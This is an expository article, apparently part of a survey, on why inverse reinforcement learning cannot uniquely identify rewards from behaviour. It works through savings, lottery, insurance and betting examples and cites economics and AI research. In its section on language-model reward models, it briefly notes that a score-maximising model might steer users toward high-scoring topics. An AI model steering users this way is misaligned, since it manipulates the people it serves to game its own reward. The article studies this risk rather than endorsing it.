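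For example, suppose a person is either short of money or comfortable, and each year either saves their spare cash or spends it on lottery tickets. If we ignore the tiny chance of a jackpot, saving always makes them comfortable the next year, and buying tickets always leaves them short. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward next year counts half as much as one now.

Suppose first that the person always takes the best action, and that they save every year. A reward of zero for every action in every state fits this behaviour, because every policy then earns a total of zero and saving is as good as anything else. It would also have fit if the person had played every year, or alternated. Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour has no unique solution, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give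 constant rewards as an extreme case.

Ng and Russell's 2000 method excludes the zero reward by choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule picks one answer, but it adds no evidence about what the person values. Even if we knew that saving was the single best action, rewards of 1 for saving and 0 for playing would fit as well as rewards of 1,000 and 0.

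### What occasional lapses reveal

We can learn more from a person who sometimes takes the worse action, if they do so less often when it is much worse. The usual behaviour model for this is the softmax rule, which sets the probability of taking action a in state s at

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / (sum of e^(Q(s, b)) over all actions b).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and following the same rule afterwards:

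Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)],

where E is the average over the states the action may lead to, and V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing, which equals the natural logarithm of the sum in the first formula. With two actions, this is the same rule as the one for pairwise comparisons, with Q in place of the score. If the rewards were twice as large and the choices twice as noisy, the behaviour would be the same, so researchers fix the amount of noise and measure rewards in those units.

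Suppose our person gets 4 units of reward each year they are comfortable and none when they are short, and does not care about saving or playing for its own sake. In either state, saving brings 4 more units next year than playing does, and those count as 2 now. The person therefore saves with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88 percent of the time.

Economists and computer scientists reached the softmax rule separately. In the economists' version, people always take the action that is best for them at that moment, but they have passing reasons that the observer cannot see. In the computer scientists' version, people get a small bonus for being unpredictable. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two versions produce the same choice probabilities under standard assumptions about the size and average of the hidden reasons. So a record of states and actions cannot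 show whether someone who plays the lottery 12 percent of the time had a good reason on those occasions or was varying their behaviour.

### Rewards that produce the same choices

Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward function to

r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s).

The person's choices stay exactly the same. To see why, suppose that the change lowers the value of every state s by h(s), so that V(s) becomes V(s) − h(s). The new Q is then

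r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s) + β E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s).

The two terms in h(s′) cancel, leaving the old Q minus h(s), which is the same for every action in that state. Subtracting the same number from every action's value does not change the softmax probabilities. It also lowers V(s) by h(s), as we supposed, so the calculation is consistent.

The change subtracts h(s) from the reward in the present state and adds h(s′) when the person reaches the next one, where h(s′) is then subtracted. Over a lifetime these terms cancel except for the first subtraction, which no choice can affect. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this change in 1999, and computer scientists call it potential shaping.

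In our example, let h be 4 when the person is comfortable and 0 when they are short.

| State | Action | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Save | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Short | Play | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Comfortable | Save | 4 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | 2 |
| Comfortable | Play | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |

The original reward function describes someone who values being comfortable and saves to become so, while the new one describes someone who enjoys saving and does not care whether they are comfortable. Both people save 88 percent of the time in both states, so we cannot tell them apart by their choices.

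For an agent that follows the softmax rule, potential shaping is the only source of ambiguity. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one unknown for each state, which is the value of h there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with infinitely many states, such as every possible level of wealth, though the rewards for anything that never happens also remain undetermined.

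### When the difference matters

The two people would behave differently if saving had different results. Suppose saving makes a person comfortable only half of the time. Someone who values comfort then gains an average of 2 units next year by saving, which count as 1 unit today, so they save 73 percent of the time. Someone who enjoys saving itself saves as often as before. The gap between them would widen if a generous state pension made everyone comfortable whether or not they saved.

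| What happens the following year | How often a person who values comfort saves | How often a person who enjoys saving saves |
|---|---|---|
| Savers are always comfortable, players never | 88% | 88% |
| Savers are comfortable half of the time, players never | 73% | 88% |
| Everyone is comfortable | 50% | 88% |

A government that estimated the wrong reward function from the first row would badly misjudge the pension's effect, even though its model fit the earlier data perfectly. Similarly, Robert Lucas famously warned economists in 1976 that a model of how people behave under one policy may fail under another, because people adapt to the change.

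Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. For a person who starts out short and values comfort, saving every year brings 4 units a year from next year on, which are worth 4 in total after discounting. For a person who enjoys saving, it brings 2 units a year from now on, which are also worth 4. Playing every year is worth nothing to either. So even without knowing which person we are watching, we can say that always saving is 4 units better than always playing. Under the pension, the difference would be 0 for the person who values comfort and still 4 for the person who enjoys saving.

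Their proof uses the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action as a stand-in for the unknown reward. This stand-in always reproduces the observed behaviour. In the example it is about −0.13 for saving and −2.13 for playing, which is the reward function of the person who enjoys saving, minus a constant. It treats every choice as if the person cared only about the present. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make the same assumption.

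### One problem in two fields

Rawat and Rust trace the same discovery through economics and computer science. Economists who studied sequences of choices, including V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller in 1993 and John Rust in 1994, found that behaviour alone does not determine rewards. In computer science, Ng and his colleagues reached the result about potential shaping in 1999, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave a full account for economists in 2002. Economists wanted to predict the effects of new policies, so they added assumptions that would single out one reward function. Computer scientists mostly wanted to train a program to do what an expert did, so any reward function that reproduced the expert's behaviour was good enough.

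A reward that includes the effects of potential shaping is no longer good enough when the program has to work somewhere new. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations. One method learned a reward that was mixed up with the robot's original way of moving, and the robot failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method tried to separate the reward from the effects of potential shaping, and the robot used that reward to learn to crawl.

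### Assumptions that single out one reward function

The economists' usual solution is to assume that the reward for one action is already known in every state. This provides one extra fact per state, exactly the number missing. Kang sets out the calculation. If the known reward is zero, then

V(s) = β E[V(s′)] − ln π(a|s),

where a is the action with the known reward and the average is over the states it leads to.

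Suppose playing the lottery is worth nothing in either state. The person plays 12 percent of the time, so −ln π is about 2.13. Playing always leaves them short, so V(short) = 0.5 × V(short) + 2.13, which gives a value of about 4.25. The value of being comfortable is the same. Saving has a Q of 4.25 + ln 0.88, or about 4.13. Subtracting the discounted value of next year, about 2.13, leaves a reward of 2 for saving, so we have recovered the person who enjoys saving.

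If the person values comfort, this answer is wrong, because playing while comfortable is worth 4 to them, not 0. We could not detect the error from the data. Kang calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", which is true in the sense that it never makes the model fit worse. But the assumption does determine what the model predicts when circumstances change, so Rawat and Rust are right to call it "far from innocuous".

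The assumption is most credible when the action takes the person out of the situation. Rawat and Rust cite a study of readers who decide after each instalment of a story whether to pay for the next. The study's researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing more from the story. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward across the actions in each state would also be enough. That average could come from separate data that include measured rewards.

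Another common assumption, which the method that taught the robot to crawl relies on, is that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. In our example, the only reward function of this kind that fits is the one that rewards comfort, apart from an arbitrary constant. Two standard assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the same saver. Kang adds that a state-only reward is not enough to guarantee that the robot's method finds the right answer. The result of each action must also be certain, the states must be connected in a suitable way, and the training must fully succeed.

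### Watching the same person in two environments

More varied data can replace these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a softmax agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify its reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward. This constant doesn't affect the agent's choices in any environment.

In the example, let x be the reward for saving in itself and c the reward for being comfortable. When saving always works, the person saves 88 percent of the time, which implies an advantage of 2 units for saving. When it works half of the time, a person who saves 73 percent of the time reveals an advantage of 1 unit. Therefore

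x + 0.5c = 2 and x + 0.25c = 1,

so c is 4 and x is 0. If the person had kept saving 88 percent of the time, both right-hand sides would have been 2, and we would have found that c is 0 and x is 2.

The environments have to differ in how much the person's choice changes the chance of each outcome. Suppose that in one environment savers have a 90 percent chance of being comfortable and players have a 10 percent chance, while in another the chances are 80 percent for savers and zero for players. Saving raises the chance of comfort by 80 percentage points in both, so the person behaves the same way in both and we learn nothing new.

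Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for two discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the person who values comfort would save 73 percent of the time even if saving always worked, and we would get the same pair of equations. In practice, this means comparing a patient person with an impatient one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies pairs of experts who have the same reward function but different environments or discount factors. A shared reward function is plausible for two robots with the same task, but two people who differ in patience probably also differ in what they enjoy. Even one person's tastes may change when they move to a country with a better pension.

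### What each kind of data leaves open

People can also reveal their rewards by comparing outcomes instead of acting. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what would remain undetermined about a reward even with unlimited data of several kinds. It assumes that the data come from one known environment and that the behaviour model is correct. A "sequence" in the table is a series of states and actions, such as five years of saving and playing.

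| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Actions of someone who always chooses the best | Everything except which actions are best |
| Choices that follow the softmax rule | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of sequences of any length, starting anywhere | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences from the usual starting points | Potential shaping with the same h at every starting point, and rewards for events that never come up |
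| Error-free comparisons of sequences of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything but their order and sign |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete sequences | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete sequences, and also the scale |

The second row includes an ambiguity that arises when rewards depend on how an action turns out. If a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, we can lower the reward for losing by 1 unit and raise the reward for winning by 999,999 units without changing the average reward or the person's choices. A buyer who enjoys every draw and a buyer who would enjoy only winning can therefore behave identically. If the lottery doubled the chance of winning, the second buyer would become much keener to play, while the first might be hardly any keener.

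Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits the old data perfectly could imply any average reward for an action whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome, though the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

None of this matters if the only aim is to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data, because most kinds of data in the table are enough for that. Error-free comparisons are the exception, since they may reveal only the order of the outcomes. Almost everyone prefers $1,050,000 to $50,000, and $50,000 to $40,000, but that order doesn't show whether they will buy insurance or lottery tickets.

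Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. For example, if people pick B over A 73 percent of the time and C over B 95 percent of the time, the standard rule puts the gaps at one point and three points. If people always picked the better option, both gaps would look the same. Skalse and colleagues stress that this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

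The scores may also be a poor guide to choices between gambles, because they reflect how consistently people choose between guaranteed outcomes. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, an even chance of A or C averages 2 points, so a program that maximised the expected score would choose it over a guaranteed B. Yet people may pick C over B very reliably and still refuse to risk B for it. Asking them to choose between B and the gamble would test their attitude to risk directly. If they prefer B, its utility must be more than halfway from A's to C's, however often they make mistakes when choosing between guaranteed outcomes.

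### Scores for answers to different questions

Developers of language models use noisy comparisons to train reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers. People usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Their choices can therefore show how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, but adding the same number to the scores of all the answers to that prompt would not change the model's predictions of what people choose.

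Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine. Rawat recovers the rewards using the formula behind direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. In the example, the engine's mileage corresponds to the prompt and the two actions correspond to the answers. The formula compares how often the trained model takes each action with how often it did so before training.

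| Mileage | Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards give the correct difference between keeping and replacing at each mileage, which is 1.5 units for low mileage and 0.7 for high. But comparisons between the two mileages are wrong. Keeping a low-mileage engine is 0.8 units better than keeping a high-mileage one, yet its recovered reward is slightly lower.

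This does no harm if a program only has to choose the best answer to a given prompt, but it can mislead someone who uses the scores to decide which prompts the model handles well. If a reward model gives a poem 7 points and a medical answer 5, people's comparisons between answers to the same prompt give no reason to think the poem is more useful. The levels also matter in a conversation, where one answer affects what the user asks next. A program that tried to maximise its total score might steer users towards topics that happen to score highly.

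Comparing answers to different prompts would determine the reward levels. Asking people to compare each answer with giving no answer would also work, provided that giving no answer is worth the same for every prompt. Giving no answer would then play the role of the economists' known-reward action. Rawat also points out that comparisons give no information about kinds of answer that nobody compared, so the scores for unusual answers depend on how the reward model generalises.

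### Learning attitudes to risk as well

Standard IRL assumes that people maximise the expected sum of their rewards. This allows for some dislike of risk, because the reward for spending money can be concave. But it also implies that people are indifferent between a policy with a certain total reward and a risky policy with the same expected total.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a person always behaves the same way in the same state. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which this seems wrong. A person can take €50 for certain or take a risk that pays either €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect that most people would take the risk if they had already collected €1,000, but would take the €50 if they had collected nothing. Standard IRL cannot represent this pattern unless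 the state includes the money collected so far. Adding that would solve the problem in principle, but the number of states could grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the person maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each step and U is an increasing utility function of the total. If U is a straight line, this is standard IRL. A curved U adds an attitude to risk in the total.

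Lazzati and Metelli treat the rewards as known and try to learn only the utility function U. A person's choices in one environment do not identify U, because they only show that the person prefers some gambles to others. The insurance and lottery purchases in the earlier example do not identify it either, since utility curves made of three straight lines, with a wide range of slopes, fit both. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a utility function can fit all of a person's behaviour in one environment and still predict it wrongly when the probabilities or the rewards change. Observing the person in several environments reduces the problem.

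They leave the harder task of learning the rewards and U together for future work. An example shows why one choice at a time is not enough. Suppose one person's reward each day is the square root of the dollars they spend that day, and their U is a straight line. Another person's reward is the number of dollars they spend, and their U is the square root of the total. Both consider an even chance of $100 or nothing, to spend on a single day, worth exactly $25. But if they can choose, without any risk, between $100 to spend today and $50 to spend on each of two days, the first person prefers to spread the spending, because two rewards of about 7.1 are better than one of 10. The second person does not care, because the total is $100 either way.

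Lazzati and Metelli prove that U has no effect on behaviour when the result of every action is certain, so choices without risk can help to reveal the rewards. Choices between gambles can then reveal U. But this works only if people maximise expected utility and know the odds. If someone overweights a small chance of a large reward, the method will attribute their choices to a convex U.

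## What if the learner does not know what people believe or how they err?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the person believes and which rule turns their rewards into choices. An observer of real people usually has to infer both along with the rewards, so many more explanations fit the same behaviour.

### How beliefs and values trade off

A homeowner believes that there is a 2 percent chance of a fire this year. When they compare insurance policies, they value each one at

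0.02 × u(money after a fire) + 0.98 × u(money without a fire).

Their neighbour thinks a fire is half as likely, but any amount of money has twice as much utility to them after a fire, perhaps because they would need it more. Halving 0.02 gives 0.01. Since 0.01 and 0.98 add up to only 0.99, we divide both by 0.99 to get proper probabilities, which are about 1.01 percent and 98.99 percent. The neighbour therefore values each policy at

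0.0101 × 2u(money after a fire) + 0.9899 × u(money without a fire).

This is the first formula divided by 0.99. Dividing every policy's value by the same number does not change how the policies rank, so the two homeowners make the same choice from any set of policies. If u is a straight line, both would pay up to $200 to insure against losing $10,000.

The two would respond differently to new information. If a fire inspector convinced both of them that the chance of a fire was 1 percent, the homeowner would pay only $100, but the neighbour would still pay about $198.

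Economists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of money depends on how the world turns out, as the neighbour's does. The trade-off works for any number of states. If π(s) is the probability of state s, u(s, x) is the utility of x dollars in that state and a(s) is any positive number, we can replace them with

π(s) × a(s) / (sum of π(t) × a(t) over all states t) and u(s, x) / a(s)

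without changing any choice. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, presents this as a sign of how arbitrary the split between beliefs and values is.

### Betting on an operation

Robert Aumann described the best-known case in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze published in 1987. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Smith is a surgeon, so his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets.

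Suppose Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of living, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet that pays $100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He bets exactly like someone who thinks she has a two-in-three chance of living and would value money equally either way. His choices obey all of Savage's axioms, so a theorist who infers the two-in-three belief from them cannot detect the mistake. If Smith would not care about money at all after her death, he would never bet that she would die, and the theorist would conclude that he was certain she would live.

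Choices can reveal some kinds of state-dependent utility. Suppose grief would make Smith more cautious, so that the utility of a sum of money would be its square root if his wife died but the sum itself if she lived. He could bet on her death, which has a 50 percent chance, or on an event that has a 10 percent chance and can happen only if she lives. With a $100 prize, he prefers the bet on the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a $9 prize, he prefers the bet on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. If money had the same utility in both states, no fixed beliefs could explain both bets, so the theorist would at least know that something was wrong.

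Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, quotes Savage's reply to Aumann, which agreed that the problem was "serious" but said he would put up with it until someone found a better approach. Other theorists considered the problem harmless, because the wrong beliefs combined with the wrong utilities still predict every bet correctly. Tsakas objects that people often want to know beliefs for other reasons. An investor asks a property expert about future house prices to decide what to buy, not to predict what the expert will buy. Smith's wife has a similar reason for asking about her chances.

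Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use evidence beyond actual choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. Tsakas proposes a method that still relies on bets, but on a different question. Suppose a woman's husband is paralysed, and she thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. Ordinary bets on his recovery would not reveal this belief, because she would value money more if he recovered. Instead, he joins a drug trial that gives him an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and the researcher offers her two bets on whether he got the placebo. One counts only if he recovers, and the other counts only if he does not. Each bet concerns one state of his health, so the value of money in that state affects both sides of the bet equally and cancels out.

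For example, her bets might show that she would put the chance of a placebo at 25 percent if he recovered and 56.25 percent if he did not. If r is the overall chance of recovery in her view, these figures must average out to the known 50 percent:

0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.2.

The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 10 percent, which is the chance she gives him of recovering without the drug. Her ordinary bets can then show how much more she would value money if he recovered.

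The method assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly and that, once she knows whether he recovered, she does not care which treatment he had. Her bets cannot test the second assumption, but it is much more plausible than assuming that she would value money equally whether or not he recovered.

### Any reward fits some planner

Smith and the woman both maximise expected utility perfectly. Real people also make mistakes, and an observer may not know which ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy,

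π = p(R).

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, and so can already predict what the person will do in every state. They prove that every possible reward function fits this policy when combined with some planner, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy.

The theorem allows some absurd explanations of a person who insures their home every year and buys a lottery ticket every week. They might want nothing and act purely out of habit. They might be perfectly rational and value each action for its own sake. Or they might hate doing both, but always choose whatever they hate most.

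When the behaviour model was correct, observing a person in two sufficiently different environments could identify their rewards. That does not work here, because a planner can also be found that fits whatever the person does in a new environment. An assistant that knows nothing about the planner could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by how far a policy falls short of the best one. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes this shortfall at least half the largest possible.

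### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones.

The simplest explanation of someone's behaviour has a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's policy. With a few more lines of code, a program can give a reward of 1 to every action in that policy and 0 to every other action, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the resulting explanation, the person values each action for its own sake. This explanation is at most slightly longer than the simplest one, however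 much of the person's behaviour we observe.

A similar argument applies if we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back. The person's behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether the person is pursuing money competently or trying to lose it and failing.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation would be much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would also have to distinguish errors from values, and people disagree about which is which. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked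 people about Allais's choices. The respondents disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list.

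A few lines of code may also matter more than the argument suggests. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, which makes an explanation that is 20 bits longer about a million times less likely. The correct explanation could therefore still be by far the most likely if it happened to be the simplest, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

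People constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what is normal to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. For example, overvaluing Oprea's riskless boxes is a mistake only if people do not want to give money away. Asking people what they want also requires an assumption about how their answers, which are a kind of behaviour, relate to what they want.

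### Four explanations and one bet

The choice of assumptions can matter a great deal when a program acts for someone. Suppose an AI assistant manages the savings of the person in our example, who has $50,000 and has bought the $110 policy and the $2 ticket. The assistant can stake $1,500 of their money on a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000,000. The bet returns $1,000 on average, so it loses an average of $500. All four explanations fit the two purchases, but they imply different decisions about the bet.

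If the person has the three-line utility curve, losing the first $1,000 of the stake lowers their utility by 1,000 units. Losing the other $500 takes them below $49,000 and lowers it by another 1,000. Winning would take them from $48,500 to $1,048,500 and add about 2,088,000 units. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that gain is worth about 2,088 units, which is more than the 2,000 they give up by paying the stake, so the assistant should take the bet.

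If they weight probabilities according to the 1992 formula, they give a 1-in-1,000 chance a weight of about 0.0145. If they also value money in proportion to its amount, the bet is worth about $14,500 to them, and the assistant should again take it.

If they have logarithmic utility and bought the ticket for fun, the stake costs

ln 50,000 − ln 48,500 ≈ 0.0305,

while the chance of winning adds

0.001 × (ln 1,048,500 − ln 48,500) ≈ 0.0031.

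The shortfall is equivalent to about $1,370, whereas the ticket needed to provide only $1.85 worth of fun, so the fun would have to be about 740 times as great to justify the bet. The stake is 750 times the price of the ticket, so the assistant should refuse unless the fun grows almost in proportion to the stake.

If the person has logarithmic utility and bought the ticket because they overestimated the odds, an assistant that knows the true odds should also refuse the bet. The person might object, because if they overestimated the chance of winning this bet thirteenfold too, they would put it at about 1 in 76 and want the assistant to go ahead.

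| Why the person bought the ticket | Utility the stake costs | Expected utility the bet brings | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex utility | 2,000 | 2,088 | Take the bet |
| Probability weighting | 1,500 | About 14,500 | Take the bet |
| Enjoyment | 0.0305 | 0.0031 | Refuse |
| False belief, now corrected | 0.0305 | 0.0031 | Refuse |

Even if the assistant knew which explanation was correct, it might not know whether to take the bet. If each dollar below $49,000 is worth 3 units instead of 2, the three-line curve still fits both purchases, but paying the stake means giving up 2,500 units, and the assistant should refuse. The milder weighting that barely explained both purchases, with an α of 0.98 in Prelec's formula, makes the bet worth only about $1,300. An assistant that regards the weights as a distortion would value the bet at its average return of $1,000 and refuse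 it.

Taking the bet is as bad as losing about $1,350 for a person with logarithmic utility, while refusing it is only as bad as losing about $88 for a person with the original three-line curve.

### How accurate does the behaviour model have to be?

A learner has to assume something about how people choose, and the assumption will never be completely accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. A behaviour model is misspecified if it differs from how the person chooses, and the practical question is how much misspecification a learner can tolerate.

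Some of the learner's errors are harmless. If it assumes that people's choices are twice as noisy as they are, it will infer rewards that are all twice as large as they should be, but it will still rank every policy correctly.

Other errors look small but are more serious. Suppose a person chooses at random 1 percent of the time and otherwise follows the softmax rule. A learner that knew the true rewards but did not allow for the random choices would always predict how often the person chooses an option to within half a percentage point. But suppose the learner has to infer the rewards from the choices. The person chooses an option that is 10 units better than the alternative about 99.5 percent of the time, and an option that is 100 units better equally often. The learner will conclude that both options are about 5.3 units better. A program that used these figures would prefer a 60 percent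 chance of the smaller benefit to a 50 percent chance of one that is really ten times as large.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate work out the exact conditions under which the error in the reward function stays below a given limit when the model is misspecified. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

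The size of an error depends on how we measure it. Hong and colleagues (2023) used the ordinary distance between two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that reward functions can be close by this measure but very different in practice, or far apart but similar in practice. For example, doubling every reward can produce a distant reward function without changing which policy is best.

These results describe possible failures rather than typical ones. In experiments with several models from psychology, Chan and colleagues (2021) also found that misspecification could cause large errors, but that making the model more accurate could reduce them. This suggests that improving a behaviour model is worthwhile even if it remains imperfect.

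### Wrong about the facts, not the values

A learner's model of people is often wrong in ways that have nothing to do with biases. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café and finds it closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. If a person keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that ignores forgetting may conclude that they like resetting them.

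The same problem can spoil the test that identified a saver's rewards by observing the saver in two environments. Someone who values only comfort will save less often if they know that saving now works only half the time. If they don't know, they will save as often as before, and a learner that assumes they know will wrongly conclude that they enjoy saving for its own sake.

A learner can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. Many uninsured homeowners told the Federal Reserve that they could not afford a policy. A learner that assumed these homeowners could afford one would infer that they did not mind the risk.

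A learner can predict a person's actions accurately and still misunderstand the person. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 percent of the time. A learner that understands the goal but makes small mistakes about how the person pursues it could easily do worse. Choosing between them by overall accuracy might therefore favor the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on the last day.

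### Learning the errors along with the values

One way to reduce misspecification is to list errors people might make, then infer a person's values together with which of those errors they make. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took this approach in 2015, with errors such as short-sighted planning and giving too much importance to the present.

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work or relax. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1 unit whichever day she does it, and the learner wants to know how much she values finishing. Finishing earlier is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice does it on the last day.

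People often behave like this when they discount hyperbolically, which means that the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more gently after that. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t, and finishing is worth 2.5 units to her on the day after she does the work. If we ignore the slight advantage of finishing early, working today is worth

−1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25,

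while working tomorrow is worth

−1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33.

So she decides to work tomorrow, and makes the same decision every day until the last. On the last day, she can only choose between 0.25 and nothing, so she does the work. She cares about the task, even though she puts it off for eight days.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. One assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days instead of doing a task, it assigned a very high probability that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the task, its estimate of what finishing was worth to her rose to little more than it had been at the start. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and inferred her discounting, the noise and the reward together. It never assigned a high probability that she did not care about finishing.

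This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the learner's hypotheses included only two kinds of planner. They excluded the possibility that Alice hates finishing papers and always does what she hates. The method works only if the list of possible errors includes the error the person makes.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) show that even a learner that correctly models people as discounting hyperbolically generally cannot identify the best policy for them from their behaviour.

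Another approach is to learn the planner from data instead of listing possible errors. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried two versions of this in 2019. In one, the learner was given the rewards for some tasks, so it could compare the person's behaviour with the best policy and assume similar errors elsewhere. In the other, the learner assumed that the person was close to rational, then adjusted its planner to fit their behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps had significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann, however, called an early version of this work a promising first try.

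Oprea's riskless boxes are one task with known rewards. A learner could measure how much a person overvalues a guaranteed $2.50 and correct their valuation of a 10 percent chance of $25 by the same amount. But this would help only if the person makes the same errors in both tasks, and Oprea and his critics disagree about whether people do.

### When the observer knows the goal

Beliefs can be hard to infer even if we know exactly what an agent wants and that it always chooses the best action given its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict what such an agent will do in a new environment. They assume the agent is an AI system that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was trained.

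In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 percent of patients naturally have healthy blood pressure. A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. Overall, B works for 60 percent of patients and A for 40 percent, so the AI chooses B.

Suppose a hospital uses the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The training data show how well the treatments work for the 40 percent whose blood pressure would be healthy without the drug, but not for the 60 percent whose blood pressure is healthy only because of it. Almost any prediction the AI made about the second group would be consistent with the data.

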